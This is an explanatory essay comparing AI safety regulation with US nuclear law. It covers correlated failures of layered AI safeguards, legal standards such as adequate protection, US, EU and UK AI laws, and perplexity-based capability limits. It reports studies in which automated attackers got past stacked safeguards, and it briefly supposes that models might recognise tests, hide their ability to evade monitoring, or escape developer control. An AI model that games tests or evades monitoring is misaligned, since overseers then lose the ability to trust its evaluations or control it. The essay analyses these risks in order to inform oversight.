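*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were AI judges, general chat models that read the action and give a verdict. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should block.

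| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 0.46, far above the 0.1 in the pump example. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company.

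The near-perfect multiplication in the first row should be interpreted cautiously. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent, and nobody was adapting the actions to get past them. Even an independent layer can be weak. The rules missed 53 per cent of a set of cloud-computing and similar actions that they were not written for. Adding rules for such actions cut the rule layer's overall misses by a fifth but gave no extra protection when combined with three judges, because the judges had already caught the same cases.

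*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on two small open models, using automated attackers that knew which safeguards they faced. On the main model, the six weaker safeguards each let through between 65 and 75 per cent of attacks when tested alone. If they failed independently, multiplying the six rates would predict that 14 per cent of attacks get past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful estimate of 47 per cent by counting the harmful requests on which all six had failed separately. When they attacked the six together, 57 per cent of attacks succeeded.

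Multiplication fails so badly here partly because several of the safeguards did almost nothing. Without safeguards, the model resisted 26 per cent of attacks, and multiplying the six rates in effect counts that resistance six times. The remaining gap, from 47 to 57 per cent, arose because safeguards interact when they run in sequence. For example, one may change the text that the next one checks.

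The study also suggests that safeguards can fail together for reasons other than shared technology. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, and this explained most of the correlation between the weaker safeguards. If such requests cause the joint failures, replacing one supplier with another will not prevent them. Both models date from 2023 and are far smaller than frontier models, so the percentages do not apply to current commercial safeguards, but the warning about calculating the strength of a whole system from tests of its parts probably does.

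### Why partly correlated layers still help

Supporters of layering can reply that a second layer does not have to be independent to be worth having. It helps whenever it stops something that the first one missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation for two layers that see the same input, where *p₁* and *p₂* are their failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

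If two layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, both fail in 1 per cent of cases when the correlation between their failures (*ρ*) is 0, in 4.6 per cent when it is 0.4, and in 10 per cent when it is 1. In Yang's test, the second AI judge still halved the number of missed actions.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that layers at different stages cover different kinds of failure, so none can replace the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Yang's results support using different mechanisms much more strongly than they support using models from different companies.

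The reply is sound, but extra layers also block more harmless requests. The strongest safeguard in the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed let through 3 per cent of attacks by itself and blocked 26 of 100 harmless requests. All seven together let through 2 per cent, a difference too small to be sure of, and blocked 83 harmless requests. But against a second kind of attack, the strongest safeguard let through 19 per cent, so a developer who kept only that one would have been relying on attackers to use the first kind.

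AI safeguards also differ from pumps because an attacker can look for a weakness that several safeguards share. The correlation between failures measured against one attacker may underestimate the correlation against a more skilled one.

### Data that would reveal shared failures

A developer's ordinary records may not show how often layers would fail together, because a request blocked by the first filter may never reach the later layers. To measure this, testers would have to run each harmful request through every layer, even after one had blocked it, and record each result. They would also need to test the model without safeguards, as a baseline, and attack the complete system.

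The records should include which model actually gave each verdict. In 50 of 112 batches for one of Yang's judges, the supplier used a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of those 50, only the record of each call revealed the change. Without these records, a developer could believe that two layers run on different models when they don't.

The most informative cases are those that get past the first layer. By the earlier formula, if a second layer catches all 29 of 29 such cases, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about 1 in 10. But if the first layer fails only once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 29,000 attempts to collect those 29 cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider this an open problem, because their method gives the least information about the strongest safeguards.

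The nuclear industry deals with scarce data by pooling it. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates rates of common-cause failure from 15 years of records across US plants. Even the pooled records included almost no such failures for one type of steam-driven pump, because only five reactors had two or more of these pumps, so the estimates for that type come mostly from other equipment. AI developers could also pool reports of incidents and near misses, noting which layers failed and why, though their data would go out of date much sooner.

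A regulator can test whether safeguards survive a shared failure before anyone has estimated β. The reactor rules treat failures with one cause as a single failure. If a single-failure test for AI did the same, testers would switch off all the layers that share a model, supplier or account system, then check whether the remaining layers still keep attacks within the limit.

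## Adequate protection and reasonable assurance as legal standards

A regulator with results from such tests still needs a legal standard for judging whether they are good enough. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, US regulators may license a nuclear plant to operate only if they find that it will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define how much protection is adequate.

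The regulator's own rules add a second phrase, "reasonable assurance". Adequate protection is the level of safety a plant must reach, and reasonable assurance is how confident the regulator must be that the plant reaches it. A reactor could be safe and still not get a licence if its owner can't show that it is safe.

Early versions of a California bill on frontier AI also required "reasonable assurance". In nuclear law, the meaning of that phrase depends on a regulator, a large body of rules and a series of court decisions, all of which are much less developed in AI law.

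### Building first and proving safety later

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, gave a company a provisional permit to build a new type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The AEC's advisory committee had been noncommittal at best about the reactor's safety. When three trade unions objected, the AEC replied that it had reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run there without undue risk. It also admitted that nobody had yet positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

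In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the unions' demand for a definitive safety finding before construction. The majority held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, in which a company would get a construction permit, build the reactor, then apply for a licence to operate it. The safety finding for the permit could rest on incomplete information about a general type of reactor, while the finding for the licence concerned the final design and required more confidence. The majority thought this sensible because reactors were changing fast and engineers might solve some problems during construction.

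The unions also feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent heavily on construction. The government conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider that investment, and the majority said that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, doubted that the AEC could ignore the money in practice. He wrote that once millions had been invested, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive project that turns out to be useless.

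The AEC did license the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, although no significant radioactivity escaped. The accident doesn't prove Douglas right, since an earlier review might not have prevented the fault.

AI developers face the same pressure, because they pay for a training run before anyone can test the finished model. A regulator could make the same two findings, a provisional one before training and a stricter one before release, and disregard what the training had cost. But a half-built reactor without fuel can't release radiation, while a model may be dangerous before its training ends, so the first finding would have to cover the safety of the training itself. OpenAI's guidelines call for an argument of this kind, but the people who judge it work for the company paying for the run.

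### When the NRC may consider cost

The next dispute was about backfitting, in which the regulator orders the owner to spend more money on changes to a plant that already has a permit or licence. A 1970 rule allowed this when a change would provide "substantial, additional protection". The presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island criticised the rule for not making regulators consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. An NRC task force later criticised it too, saying that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe.

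In 1985 the NRC began requiring that the benefits of a backfit justify its costs, except for changes needed to prevent undue risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost. The NRC told the court that it would still weigh costs when deciding what counted as undue risk.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both positions. It read the Atomic Energy Act as creating two tiers of regulation. In the first, the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and then enforce it "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". In the second, the NRC may order improvements beyond adequate protection, and may weigh their costs as strictly as it likes. The court added that adequate protection does not mean "zero risk". It struck down the 1985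 rule because the rule let cost influence the first tier.

The NRC's revised rule of 1988 follows this structure.

| Reason for the change | Must the safety gain be substantial and justify the cost? |
|---|---|
| The plant breaks its licence or an existing rule | No |
| The plant needs the change for adequate protection | No |
| The NRC is defining or redefining adequate protection | No |
| The change would make an adequately safe plant safer | Yes |

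In the earlier two-pump example, giving each pump its own switchboard lowers the chance of core damage by about 1 in a million per year. Over 40 years, that prevents about a 4 in 100,000 chance of an accident. If the accident would cost $100 billion (an invented figure), the second switchboard is worth about $4 million. If the NRC treats the second switchboard as an extra, it can't justify ordering one that costs $20 million. If the NRC decides that adequate protection depends on the switchboard, the owner must install it at any price or stop operating.

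So the classification matters a great deal, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued again because the new rule had no "objective criteria" for it. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). It upheld the rule as written but left the group free to challenge how the NRC applied it.

In 1987, the majority held that Congress had left the NRC no room to weigh costs in the first tier. Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the NRC could weigh costs in the second tier, but thought the court should not have ruled on the first. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which a costly safety measure kept reactors closed, and the economic damage might kill more people than the measure saved. He considered this unlikely, but it is a real objection to ignoring cost completely. Williams accepted that Congress could amend the Act if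 such a shortage arose.

### Why adequate protection is not a number

Jamali (2015), a former adviser at the US Department of Energy, explains that Congress, the courts and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have deliberately left adequate protection undefined so that the NRC can judge it case by case. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the applicable rules, which supply most of the detail missing from the Atomic Energy Act.

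One reason for not choosing a number is that risk estimates are uncertain. Another is that the NRC and its predecessor licensed the existing plants under deterministic rules, before each plant had its own risk assessment. The later assessments generally showed that the plants met the NRC's safety goals, but Jamali notes that a few may meet them only narrowly. If those goals were the legal minimum, a revised failure rate for one type of valve could suddenly make a plant illegal.

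The safety goals, however, are stricter than the legal minimum. In its guide to licence changes, the NRC describes the benchmarks derived from them as an example of a "prudent margin above adequate protection". A plant whose core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 per year therefore doesn't automatically breach the Act, and the NRC has not set a frequency at which it would.

The commissioners decided in 1990 that they did not need a general definition. By the end of the decade, members of Congress and government auditors were complaining that the agency's safety decisions were inconsistent and hard to follow. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 1999) described a compromise in which the NRC could publish threshold values, some of them numerical, and presume that any plant that met them was adequately safe. A plant that missed them would get a closer review rather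 than automatically fail. This would have given owners a definite target without making an uncertain estimate decisive.

### Changes at the NRC since May 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It requires the NRC to make a final decision on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, and to review all its regulations. It also directs the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. The other is that operators should keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable".

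The case for the order is that excessive caution also does harm. According to the order, only two of the reactors whose construction the NRC has authorised since 1978 have begun commercial operation. It criticises the agency for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm from a lack of nuclear power, which was also Williams's concern. Supporters of the changes can add that reviewers applying an undefined standard have no obvious point at which to stop asking for more evidence, and that a deadline gives them one. They can also point out that studies of people exposed to less than 100 millisieverts, several times the dose from a typical hospital scan, give weak or inconclusive evidence of harm.

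Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object in *Fission for Algorithms* that the 18-month limit applies even to designs with no safety record. Their report comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They defend the radiation model against criticism by arguing that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model, and that the alternatives lack good data on people exposed to low doses. They also argue that the government is weakening nuclear safety to supply AI companies with electricity.

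Guerra and Khlaaf are mainly concerned about who now makes the decisions. A February 2025 order gave the White House budget office oversight of rules made by independent agencies, including the NRC. The May order directs the NRC to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits, although Guerra and Khlaaf think both departments have reasons to want faster construction. The Department of Energy has also started a pilot programme for reactors that will not need an NRC licence. If their owners later apply for one, the NRC will concentrate on new risks, such as those from design changes.

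The criticisms about the NRC's independence are stronger than those about the likelihood of an accident, for which the report has no direct evidence. A deadline need not lower the standard if the NRC has enough staff and can refuse an incomplete application. The standard is more likely to fall if officials who want more reactors also influence what counts as safe enough.

An executive order can't amend the Atomic Energy Act, so adequate protection remains the minimum. The May order directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Under the 1987 ruling, the NRC may consider economic benefits when deciding how quickly to work and which extra measures to require, but not when setting the minimum. The AEC had reached a similar conclusion in a 1973 case, saying that a plant "is no safer because it is needed".

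The Department of Energy must also ensure adequate protection at the facilities it oversees. In 2012 its deputy secretary defined the term as the measures that "permit a facility to operate safely", which is almost circular. A reactor that moves from the NRC's oversight to the department's must still meet a standard called adequate protection, but the department decides what that standard requires.

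### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

California's SB 1047 was a 2024 bill covering the most expensive AI models. Versions from before August of that year would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have provided this assurance themselves, without needing a regulator's approval to release the model.

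In August Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted amendments that replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care". Supporters of the change argued that courts had long experience with the new phrase. The new standard was also weaker, because it depends on how the developer behaved rather than on how good the evidence of safety is. A developer that ran the best tests available and got inconclusive results could show that it had taken care but could not give much assurance.

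The two approaches also treat cost differently. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand described a person as negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so by this formula a developer could reasonably leave out a $15 million safeguard that would remove the risk. A regulator using the nuclear standard could require the safeguard if it judged protection inadequate without it. Courts don't apply Hand's formula mechanically, but they do normally consider what a precaution would have cost.

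Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope, saying that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The veto therefore did not settle which of the two phrases would have worked better.

### What the newer AI laws require

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but does not require them to achieve any particular level of safety. Each framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and decides on safeguards. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk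 by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, but does not set an acceptable probability for those harms.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended law replaces the ban with duties close to California's. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

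Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, test their models, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act doesn't specify how far they must reduce the risks, and its Code of Practice leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

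| Law | Main duty | Must a public body approve the system first? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Provide "adequate protection" | Yes |
| SB 1047, early versions | Provide "reasonable assurance" | No |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Take "reasonable care" | No |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | No |
| EU AI Act | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | No, but the Commission can intervene |

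The state laws are easier to apply than a general duty of safety, because a court can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. But a company can limit its obligations by promising less. The EU duty depends less on what the company chooses to promise, although the Commission will have to decide how much mitigation is enough.

### A British request to define acceptable risk

The UK has no equivalent legislation. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first is that the framework does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The MPs say that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament.

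Several of the other gaps concern powers that the NRC already has over reactors. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Developers do not have to provide safety evidence before a release, and nobody has adequate powers to stop a release. The MPs also suggest a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Taken literally, this duty would be stricter than adequate protection, which allows some risk, so its effect would depend on how the government filled the first gap. British nuclear regulators already publish numerical limits for risk to the public, and such a definition could copy the form of these limits, though not the numbers.

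The government had not committed to legislation before the report. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The same words without an NRC

Suppose a legislature passed a one-sentence law that banned the release of any frontier model without reasonable assurance of adequate protection. A reactor applicant facing the same standard would know to send its evidence to the NRC, whose staff would compare it with detailed rules. The NRC would then have to find that the standard was met, and opponents could challenge that finding in court.

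Under the one-sentence law, an AI developer would make the finding about its own model. The first outsiders to judge that finding might be jurors who already knew the model had caused a disaster. The developer could not defend itself by showing that it had followed the rules, because the law would contain none, and its lawyers would have no earlier decisions to consult. This uncertainty might lead a cautious company to delay a harmless model. It could also allow a reckless company to release a dangerous one and argue that its assurance had been reasonable.

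The lack of detailed rules would be the easier problem to solve. The AEC approved the reactor near Detroit in 1956, 15 years before the general design criteria existed. White calls this early approach "licensing by order", in which officials decide each case largely on their own judgement, and contrasts it with the later "licensing by rule". Deciding case by case let regulators start before they had written a full set of rules, but each review took a lot of work and the results were hard to predict. In the 1970s, changing requirements forced companies to redesign reactors already under construction.

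An AI regulator could start the same way, but developers replace models too quickly for a long review of each one. The regulator might therefore have to approve a set of safeguards for a family of models, and require a new review when a model's abilities exceed those the safeguards were tested against.

### Should the standard stay open?

An open standard lets a regulator respond to new evidence without waiting for a legislature to change a numerical limit. If testers discover a new way to defeat AI safeguards, for example, the regulator can decide that protection is no longer adequate. A company also can't design its model to score just below a legal limit while remaining dangerous in other ways. And a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would depend on estimates that nobody can yet make accurately.

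The objection to an open standard is that developers and courts would have to guess what it requires. Two companies with similar models might reach opposite conclusions, and two judges might disagree about which was right. An open standard also makes it easier for political pressure to affect decisions without anyone admitting that the standard has changed. If the NRC had to defend a published numerical risk limit, outsiders would notice if the agency raised it.

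The argument for openness is convincing only if some public body has the authority to decide what the standard requires and must publish its reasons. The compromise Travers described would suit such a body. The body could presume that a model was adequately protected if, for example, its safeguards stopped a specified set of attacks with any one layer switched off and its security could withstand a specified kind of thief. A developer that missed one of these targets could still argue that its model was adequately protected, but would have to wait for the decision before releasing it. The body could also re-examine a model that had met the targets if it learned of a danger the tests had not covered.

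The regulator would still have to decide which safeguards a developer must install whatever they cost. Filters against help with biological weapons might be among them, while a small improvement to filters that already worked well might be required only if the benefit justified the cost. Williams gave a reason to decide early, namely that some safety features are cheap to include in a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. The same is probably true of some AI safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

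## Prescribed safeguards or performance targets

A prescriptive rule names the safeguards a developer must install. A performance-based rule states the result the safeguards must achieve and lets the developer choose them. Whether a rule fixes the means is separate from whether it takes account of probability, as White explains, so either kind of rule can be deterministic or probabilistic. People often use "prescriptive" to mean "deterministic" because the older nuclear rules were usually both.

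| Type of rule | Nuclear or aviation example | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive and deterministic | Keep duplicate safety cables more than 20 feet apart | Run a biological-weapons filter on every conversation |
| Performance-based and deterministic | If the largest pipe breaks, the cladding stays at or below 2,200 °F | In 150 specified attacks, nobody gets a usable method |
| Prescriptive and probabilistic | Assess a new reactor with a detailed PRA | Estimate cyber risk with a specified type of model |
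| Performance-based and probabilistic | Catastrophic failures of aircraft systems occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours | The yearly chance of a mass-casualty event stays below a fixed limit |

Rules often mix performance targets with prescription. Under the cladding limit, engineers can design the emergency pumps as they like, but an owner who chooses the Appendix K method must follow detailed instructions for the calculation.

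### Rules that require a plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation* describes another type of rule. A management-based rule requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and keep records of whether it follows the plan. Food safety rules often work this way. A meat processor identifies the steps at which contamination could occur, sets a limit for each (such as a minimum cooking temperature), and checks that staff keep to it.

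Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of rule depends on what the regulator can find out. Prescriptive rules suit an industry whose firms are so alike that one safeguard works for all. If firms differ but the regulator can measure the result, a performance target is better. Management-based rules are most useful when firms differ and the result is hard to measure.

There is some evidence that planning rules work. In a 2007 study of American factories, the economist Lori Bennear found that state laws requiring pollution-prevention plans reduced toxic releases, but only for about six years.

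Performance targets have a different weakness, which Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examined in *The Law of the Test* (2017). US rules limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit and let manufacturers choose the technology. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official test and to run their emission controls fully only during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that deception into the software, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

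### Twenty feet between cables

The NRC has both a prescriptive and a performance-based rule for fire. Appendix R, the detailed regulation it issued in 1980 after the Browns Ferry fire, applies mainly to plants licensed before 1979. Where duplicate sets of shutdown cables share a fire area outside the containment, the owner normally has to protect one set in one of these ways:

- a barrier between the sets that can withstand fire for three hours
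- more than 20 feet between the sets with nothing combustible in the gap, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression
- a one-hour barrier around one set, plus detectors and automatic suppression

An inspector can check a 20-foot separation with a tape measure. But many owners had built their plants before the rule existed and could not easily move the cables, so the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. When utilities challenged the rule in 1982, the D.C. Circuit upheld it partly because they could apply for exemptions.

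The rule also relied on fire barriers performing as rated. In the early 1990s, tests showed that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that many plants had wrapped around their cables, could fail well before its rated time, so those plants did not have the protection the rule required. Some owners planned instead for workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire, without first getting the NRC's approval.

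The alternative is NFPA 805, a standard that the National Fire Protection Association published in 2001. The NRC has let owners adopt it since 2004. The standard's main goal is to ensure that a fire does not prevent the plant from keeping its fuel in a safe and stable condition. In each area, the owner can follow fixed separation rules or use fire modelling and risk estimates to justify another arrangement. Every plant still needs basics such as a trained fire brigade and a reliable water supply.

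Suppose the cables for two emergency pumps run 12 feet apart, with no barrier between them. Under Appendix R, the owner has to add a barrier or get an exemption. Under NFPA 805, the owner might estimate that a fire starts in the room once in 500 years and has a 1 in 50 chance of damaging both cables before anyone puts it out. If both are damaged, the owner might put the chance that operators cannot cool the core another way at 1 in 20. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 2 in a million chance of core damage per year. Better detectors that halved the chance of losing both cables would reduce that to 1 in a million.

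The owner can now compare detectors with a barrier and spend the money where it helps most. But the inspector has to judge whether 1 in 50 is right, which requires a fire model and someone qualified to criticise it.

To adopt NFPA 805, owners had to trace cables throughout the plant, build a probabilistic assessment of fire risk and often modify equipment. The NRC allowed the switch in 2004 and first approved one in 2010, for the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. About half of US reactors eventually switched, including those at Browns Ferry. Their owners replaced a collection of exemptions with a single analysis, and many found and fixed weaknesses in the process. No fire has damaged a reactor core at a US commercial plant under either rule, so the accident record can't show which is safer.

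AI regulators can learn from the order in which the NRC introduced its fire rules. It first required distances and barriers, and offered a risk-based alternative only after two decades of fire research and experience with PRA. If it had set a risk target in 1980, it would have had no fire risk model good enough to check compliance.

### Choosing the measure for new reactors

Part 53 is the NRC's new set of rules for advanced reactors, which Congress asked for in 2019. White argues that the safety-goal requirement the commissioners rejected, which looked like a performance target, was partly prescriptive because applicants would in effect have needed a detailed PRA to show compliance. A simple worst-case calculation might have been enough to show that a very small reactor met the goal.

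The version proposed in 2024 instead let applicants put forward their own measure of total risk. One commissioner, David Wright, had suggested that it could be core damage frequency, the frequency of large releases or something new that the applicant could justify. White thinks such a measure can support a licence only together with other requirements, such as limits on radiation doses to workers and the public.

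This flexibility suits a new technology, but an applicant that chooses the measure may choose one that makes its design look good. The NRC can reject a bad measure because it employs people who understand reactors and it can withhold the licence.

### Where the AI rules fit

Most AI rules are management-based. SB 53 holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, and the EU's Code of Practice lets signatories choose their own risk tiers. Anthropic's policy moved from listed controls to required outcomes in October 2024, and later to "strong arguments". Anthropic acknowledges that with this flexibility, one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

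Planning rules are a sensible choice for AI by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, because the most important results are hard to measure. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they train their models in broadly similar ways, so a common set of required measures may be more practical for them than for thousands of different factories.

Frontier AI companies' own safety policies already overlap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies and found that all described safeguards for released models and 11 covered the security of model weights. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. A regulator could make the widely shared measures compulsory without much disruption. It would need evidence beyond wide adoption that they work, since a whole industry can adopt the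 same weak barrier, as many nuclear plants did with the fire barrier Thermo-Lag.

### Government hazard levels and legal limits

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have government agencies choose safeguards instead of companies. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check compliance, much as federal examiners do at large banks.

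The strongest argument for the proposal is that enforcement and liability both depend on a common standard. An examiner cannot enforce a safeguard that nobody has required, and a court struggles to decide whether a company was careless if there is no agreed practice to compare its conduct with.

The agencies could write a list of safeguards in six months, but they probably could not learn in that time which ones work at the highest levels. The proposal is modeled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, which are based on measurable stocks of material and long experience with containment. The agencies would have no comparable measurement or experience for an AI model that might evade its developer's control.

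Under Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. They would also set graduated limits on AI research that AI systems carry out autonomously, with stronger safeguards as the systems became more capable and humans less involved. Microsoft wants legislation to give governments further powers in advance, escalating from demanding information and testing to restricting access to computing power.

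Microsoft calls only for "an important, evidence-based conversation" about whether some abilities should be banned altogether, but it is more definite about AI agents. It says each agent should have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. High-consequence systems should have an external safety brake that can pause, isolate or shut them down. An inspector could check these prescriptive measures without settling whether the model is aligned. They are a minimum, because a company could meet all of them and still give an agent a badly chosen task.

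### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

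A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower values mean better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

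Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress on prediction could be an early sign of new abilities, before anyone knows what to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

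There may be little time to reach such a milestone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Moving from 0.70 to 0.68 would take models about 11 months at the older rate and about seven weeks at the newer one.

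The score also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −1,050 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, the first scores 0.70 and the second about 0.53, so the second seems far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Companies could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same test passages, which they would have to keep out of their training data.

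Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures, released Anthropic's own, and called the measure an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these reasons with figures.

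A model's prediction score does not capture what it learns from reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction score, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 on the index against o3's 149, so a limit on prediction scores would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

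Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the model scored worse at prediction without becoming less capable. If only prediction were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

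Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit measured per token. The comparisons are still persuasive because they use OpenAI's own models. Prediction can still be a useful warning, since better pretraining can give a model new abilities. But a company could satisfy the limit while building the kind of system it was meant to prevent. The cladding temperature in the reactor rule is also a substitute for the real aim, but it is physically linked to damage, and an owner can't easily make a hot core look cool to a competent inspector.

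Kaplan would also track a model's general ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would make cheating harder, because a company would have to distort several measurements at once. But a model might hide its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research has already proved hard to measure.

Another option is to limit an input. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence, but they would also need to know what the chips were used for. Westover and Sheffield would therefore count borderline work towards the limit, so that companies would gain little by relabelling it. The simplest version would count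 all of an AI company's computing, but it would also restrict safety research.

OpenAI's proposal also lacks the institutions to make any measure binding. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Which measurements and safeguards can regulators trust?

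The choice between prescribing safeguards and setting performance targets depends on how well the regulator knows which safeguards work and how accurately performance can be measured. The better choice differs for misuse, theft of the model weights and loss of control.

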